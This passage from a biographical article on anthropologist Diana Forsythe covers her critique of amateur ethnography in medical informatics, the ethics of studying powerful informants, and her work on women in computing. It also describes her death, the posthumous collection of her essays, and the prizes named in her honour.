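In 1989 Forsythe was still explaining to engineers why anthropology was relevant to them. By the mid-1990s many people in medical informatics agreed that it was worth watching users at work, and some had decided to do it themselves. A 1995 symposium on medical computing included one paper on methods for assessing clinicians' information needs and another on discovering physicians' "true needs". Forsythe wrote about the trend in "Medical Informatics Appropriates Ethnography" and planned to discuss it on a conference panel with other researchers on health information systems. In announcing the panel, Kaplan, Lau and colleagues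 called her subject "do-it-yourself ethnography" and said that well-known developers had taken it up in laboratories where she did her research.

Her fullest treatment is *It's Just a Matter of Common Sense* (1999), which appeared after her death in the journal *Computer Supported Cooperative Work*. It describes six misconceptions she had met among scientists:

1. Anyone can do ethnography, because it only takes common sense.
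2. People who work in a place are qualified to study it.
3. Ethnographers do not fix a study design in advance, so they have no systematic method.
4. Fieldwork means chatting with people and reporting what they say.
5. To find out what people do, just ask them.
6. Patterns of behavior are out there in the world, and anyone who looks and listens will find them.

She answered the first two by saying that an ethnographer has to notice and examine what insiders take for granted, including common sense, and that this is hard for an insider to do. She thought the best ethnographer was usually an outsider with long experience of the inside, who could compare the two views.

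Developers who relied on chatting with users and asking them questions were repeating the mistake knowledge engineers had made with experts. Forsythe thought a report that only passed on what users said left out the analysis.

Suppose a physician who designs software spends two afternoons watching nurses in his own hospital. He sees them copy laboratory results onto slips of paper, and designs a screen to replace the slips. An ethnographer who stayed longer might find that the nurses write slips only for patients they are worried about, and hand them over at the change of shift. The physician has seen the slips for years and is already sure they are a waste of time. Asking the nurses might not help him, because they may well say that they use the slips to keep track of results, which is true but incomplete.

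Forsythe called ethnography invisible work, meaning labor that other people do not notice or count. A developer who accompanies an anthropologist to a clinic sees her chatting and standing around, but not her training, the hours she spends writing up field notes, or her comparison of one day's notes with another's. Engineers overlooked most of an ethnographer's work, much as they overlooked their own meetings and conversations.

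In arguing that ethnography needs anthropologists, Forsythe was also defending her own job. Few hospitals or software companies could have paid an anthropologist for a year of fieldwork, so the practical alternative to amateur observation was often no observation at all. She replied that research based on these misconceptions was likely to be superficial and unreliable. This matters because a team may stop looking after doing poor fieldwork, when it would have known it hadn't looked if it had done none. She supported her case with real examples, which can show how amateur fieldwork goes wrong but not how often.

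She was also less strict in practice than readers of the essay might expect. In 1995 she, Tom Rosenal, Mark Musen and Adam Seiver published a study of information management in critical care. A critical-care clinician made the observations over a short period, with advice from an anthropologist. This arrangement costs far less than a year of professional fieldwork, and it fits her argument reasonably well because the clinician supplied the inside knowledge and Forsythe supplied the training.

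### Informants who are also colleagues

"Ethics and Politics of Studying Up in Technoscience" discusses the difficulty of studying up, which means doing anthropological research on people with at least as much power as the researcher. In 1972 the anthropologist Laura Nader urged her colleagues to do more of it, because they knew a good deal about the poor and colonized but much less about the people who ran banks, companies and government agencies.

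Anthropologists' ethical habits came largely from an older kind of fieldwork, in which the researcher was usually richer and better connected than the people she studied and went home afterwards. Her main duty was to protect them. The AcaWiki summary of Forsythe's book describes a move from this powerful and isolated position to one with less power and more dependence on informants. Forsythe's informants were also her employers, colleagues and readers.

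Consent becomes less clear in such a setting. A programmer may agree to an interview about his work, then a month later complain about a failing project to the anthropologist at the next desk without considering whether he is talking to a colleague or a researcher. The head of a laboratory can admit an anthropologist, but a student who doesn't want her there would find it hard to object. Changing people's names gives them limited protection. Forsythe's affiliations were in print, and she had published with the head of her group, so specialists could easily guess which laboratories she meant.

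Criticism is also harder when the subjects are computer scientists, who read journals as part of their work and may review the anthropologist's next grant application. Orkney farmers could read what an American anthropologist wrote about them, but few had reason to look for it in academic journals. If she publishes critical findings about computer scientists, she may lose her access, and people who helped her may feel betrayed, but softening the findings to keep their goodwill gives her readers a worse account.

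Her career gives mixed evidence about how much this dependence restrained her. She published "Blaming the User" and *Engineering Knowledge*, both sharply critical, while she was working in Pittsburgh, but she published her criticism of the migraine project two years after leaving. The delay may reflect the project's length, but she could write more freely about former colleagues than current ones.

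"Up" also describes her position only roughly. The senior scientists who controlled money and jobs had more power than she did. The graduate students who interviewed experts probably had less, at least once she was a research associate professor, and few of them could have published a reply in a sociology journal. She had much the same duty to protect these students as an anthropologist has to protect informants in a village, even though they worked in the same laboratory as people who needed little protection from her.

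### Women in computing

Forsythe presented "Disappearing Women in the Social World of Computing" to the American Anthropological Association in Atlanta in 1994. In it she examines how women and their work become invisible in computing, with her mother's career as her example. According to Stanford University Press's description of Forsythe's book, she examined the cultural mechanisms that keep engineering male-dominated and analyzed the laboratory as a "fictive kin group".

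Anthropologists use the term "fictive kin" for people who treat one another as relatives without ties of blood or marriage. Scientists in academic laboratories do something similar when they trace their descent through their advisers and speak of a professor's former students as a family. The comparison is useful because families often assign duties according to who someone is. In a laboratory that does the same, a woman hired to write programs may end up also welcoming visitors and smoothing over quarrels. Forsythe had already found that engineers tended not to count such tasks as work, so if women do more of them than men, they will seem to have done less work.

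Alexandra Forsythe's career shows two ways women can go missing from the history of a field. The dean at Brown prevented work from being done when he cut her fellowship, and she instead took a master's degree at Vassar College in 1941 while working there as an instructor. She later taught at Stanford and the University of Utah, helped establish computer science at Stanford, and co-wrote textbooks until 1978. But short histories of the Stanford department usually credit George Forsythe with founding it, because he held the formal post.

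Even the affectionate Quaker memorial to Diana in Western Friend leaves out Alexandra's textbooks, though it calls both parents pioneers in computer science. It says that George founded the Stanford department and has a campus building named in his honor. For Alexandra, it gives the date she transferred her membership to the Palo Alto meeting and the year she died. Nobody set out to slight her. A department and a building are easy to recognize as achievements, but it takes more knowledge of the period to see why an introductory textbook mattered in 1969, when the subject was so new that teachers had almost nothing to assign.

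During her 1995–96 fellowship, Forsythe began an oral history of women in computer science, again using her mother's career as an example. Oral history suits the subject because unacknowledged work tends to leave few documents. It also shares the main weakness of the knowledge engineers' interviews, which is that it relies on people's accounts of their work. An interviewer can't go back and observe a 1950s laboratory, so she has to compare those accounts with each other and with surviving papers. Alexandra had left a record in her own words, an oral history interview she gave in May 1979, less than eight months before she died.

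A daughter's account of one career cannot show how common such treatment was. The larger project might have helped show this, but Forsythe had less than two years to work on it after the fellowship began.

The last essay in the book is "George and Sandra's Daughter, Robert's Girl: Doing Ethnographic Research in My Parents' Field". Sandra was her mother, Alexandra. Both halves of the title identify Forsythe through her relation to other people, which fits her picture of the laboratory as a kind of family. Computer scientists at Stanford could identify her as the founder's daughter before she said anything about her research.

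This background also complicates her advice that an ethnographer should be an outsider with a lot of inside experience. She was an outsider by profession, but had grown up with two computer scientists in the house. That probably helped her understand how they talked and made it easier to gain access to them. It could also have left her with the blind spots she warned other insiders about, or with old family feelings about the field that had treated her mother badly. An anthropologist who writes about such a connection lets readers allow for it, although she can disclose only the influences she has noticed.

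### Her death and the book

On August 14, 1997, Forsythe was hiking with a small group in northern Alaska when she lost her footing while crossing the Sadlerochit River and drowned. She was 49. She had published three books and nearly three dozen articles, chapters and other pieces, and was working on several academic and industrial research projects. The American Anthropological Association and the Society for Social Studies of Science held memorials at their annual meetings.

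David Hess, an anthropologist of science, led the colleagues who gathered her essays for *Studying Those Who Study Us*. He edited the book and wrote its introduction. It came out in 2001, and a 272-page paperback followed in July 2002. It has twelve chapters, eleven by Forsythe and one by James Fleck, whose response to *Engineering Knowledge* comes directly before her reply. Printing Fleck's essay in full was a good decision for a memorial volume, because readers can judge the quarrel for themselves instead of relying on her description of his argument.

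The book opens with the papers on artificial intelligence and medical informatics she published from 1992 to 1994. "Artificial Intelligence Invents Itself" and the essay on the migraine project come next, followed by the chapters on studying up, on other people's use of ethnography, and on women in computing. According to the publisher, some major pieces were unpublished when she died. "Disappearing Women" was apparently one of them, since she cited it only as a conference paper. "It's Just a Matter of Common Sense" was also unpublished in 1997, but appeared in a journal two years before the book.

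The book includes none of the papers she wrote with computer scientists and physicians, such as the 1989 advice to knowledge engineers, the 1991 argument about evaluation and the 1992 study of doctors' questions. It also omits "Using Ethnography in the Design of an Explanation System", a 1995 article she wrote alone about the migraine program. These omissions are understandable in a collection of one person's essays for readers in anthropology and science studies, but someone who knows Forsythe only from the book will see much more of her criticism of software builders than of the years she spent helping them.

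The publisher quotes favorable reviews of the book. *Choice*, which advises academic libraries on what to buy, called her "a fine anthropologist and a sensitive, skilled ethnographer" and recommended the book for all collections. It said the essays should interest people concerned with team behavior as well as software. *Science Books and Film* praised the book for revealing tacit assumptions in artificial intelligence and in current anthropology. Her reply to Fleck and her essay on studying up are largely about what her own profession took for granted.

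The AcaWiki summary of Forsythe's book recommends the migraine chapter particularly to sociologists. It notes that the chapter starts with a traditional research question, how values and expectations get into technology, and answers it with evidence before discussing what the findings mean for medical informatics. The book's fourth chapter, an essay by Fleck, offers sustained criticism, but it responds to a single article and so does not cover her later work on migraine, ethnographic training or women in computing.

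### Awards and later use

Two professional groups give awards in Forsythe's name, honoring different parts of her work. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) gives its award to a paper at the intersection of informatics and the social sciences. The Committee on the Anthropology of Science, Technology and Computing (CASTAC) awards the Diana Forsythe Prize to a book or series of articles in the spirit of her "feminist anthropological research on work, science, or technology, including biomedicine".

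To its credit, medical informatics has an award named after Forsythe, though she accused the field of blaming its users. The award is given by AMIA, the field's main American association, which lists winners from 2001 to 2020. Several took up subjects close to hers. The 2002 award went to a study of the questions people ask in a surgical intensive care unit, much the same subject as her work on Pittsburgh ward rounds ten years earlier. Joel Novek, who won in 2003, wrote about gender and professional practice in a case where an automated drug distribution system was returned to its manufacturer. Nelly Oudshoorn won in 2009 for an article on the invisible work that patients and health workers do when doctors monitor heart patients remotely. Other winners wrote about nurses' notes, telemedicine in the upper Amazon, and diagnostic kiosks in California emergency departments.

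The anthropology prize dates from 1998. A committee with one member from the Society for the Anthropology of Work and two from CASTAC awards it each year at the American Anthropological Association's meeting. Hess won in 2000 and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who had long studied how people use machines, won in 2002. Both had known Forsythe and her work well and had helped write her obituary in *Social Studies of Science*. The 2001 winner, Stefan Helmreich's *Silicon Second Nature*, is an ethnography of scientists who wrote programs they regarded as a form of life. It is probably the prizewinning book closest in subject to Forsythe's research on artificial intelligence.

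Since then the prize has moved somewhat away from computing, and the winners' work now resembles Forsythe's mostly in approach. Of the 27 winners up to 2026, about six wrote mainly about computing or the people who work in it, and nearly twice as many about medicine and the body. The seven winners since 2020 have written about tea plantations, industrial pig farming, climate change, urban nature, genetics, maternal nutrition and coastal mapping.

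Since 2015 a memorial fund has given a dissertation award in her name to doctoral students at UCSF or Stanford who work on the social study of science, technology and health.

Forsythe's essay *It's Just a Matter of Common Sense* has been widely read among people who use ethnography. A European digital library for research on computing and society counts 128 works that cite it, on subjects as far from medicine as accounting, record-keeping in Finnish towns and the work of teachers in Singapore. The number of citations is a poor guide to whether researchers followed the essay's warning about superficial fieldwork.

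The 2026 anthropology prize went to V. Chitra's *Drawing Coastlines*, a study of how experts map and replan the shore of Mumbai. Chitra spent several years working alongside planners, scientists and designers, much as Forsythe had worked alongside programmers. The book also follows the Koli, a fishing community whose access to land and livelihood depends on the planners' decisions. The committee praised Chitra for attending to both groups and for using drawings of the coast to analyze how the experts use drawing as a tool.
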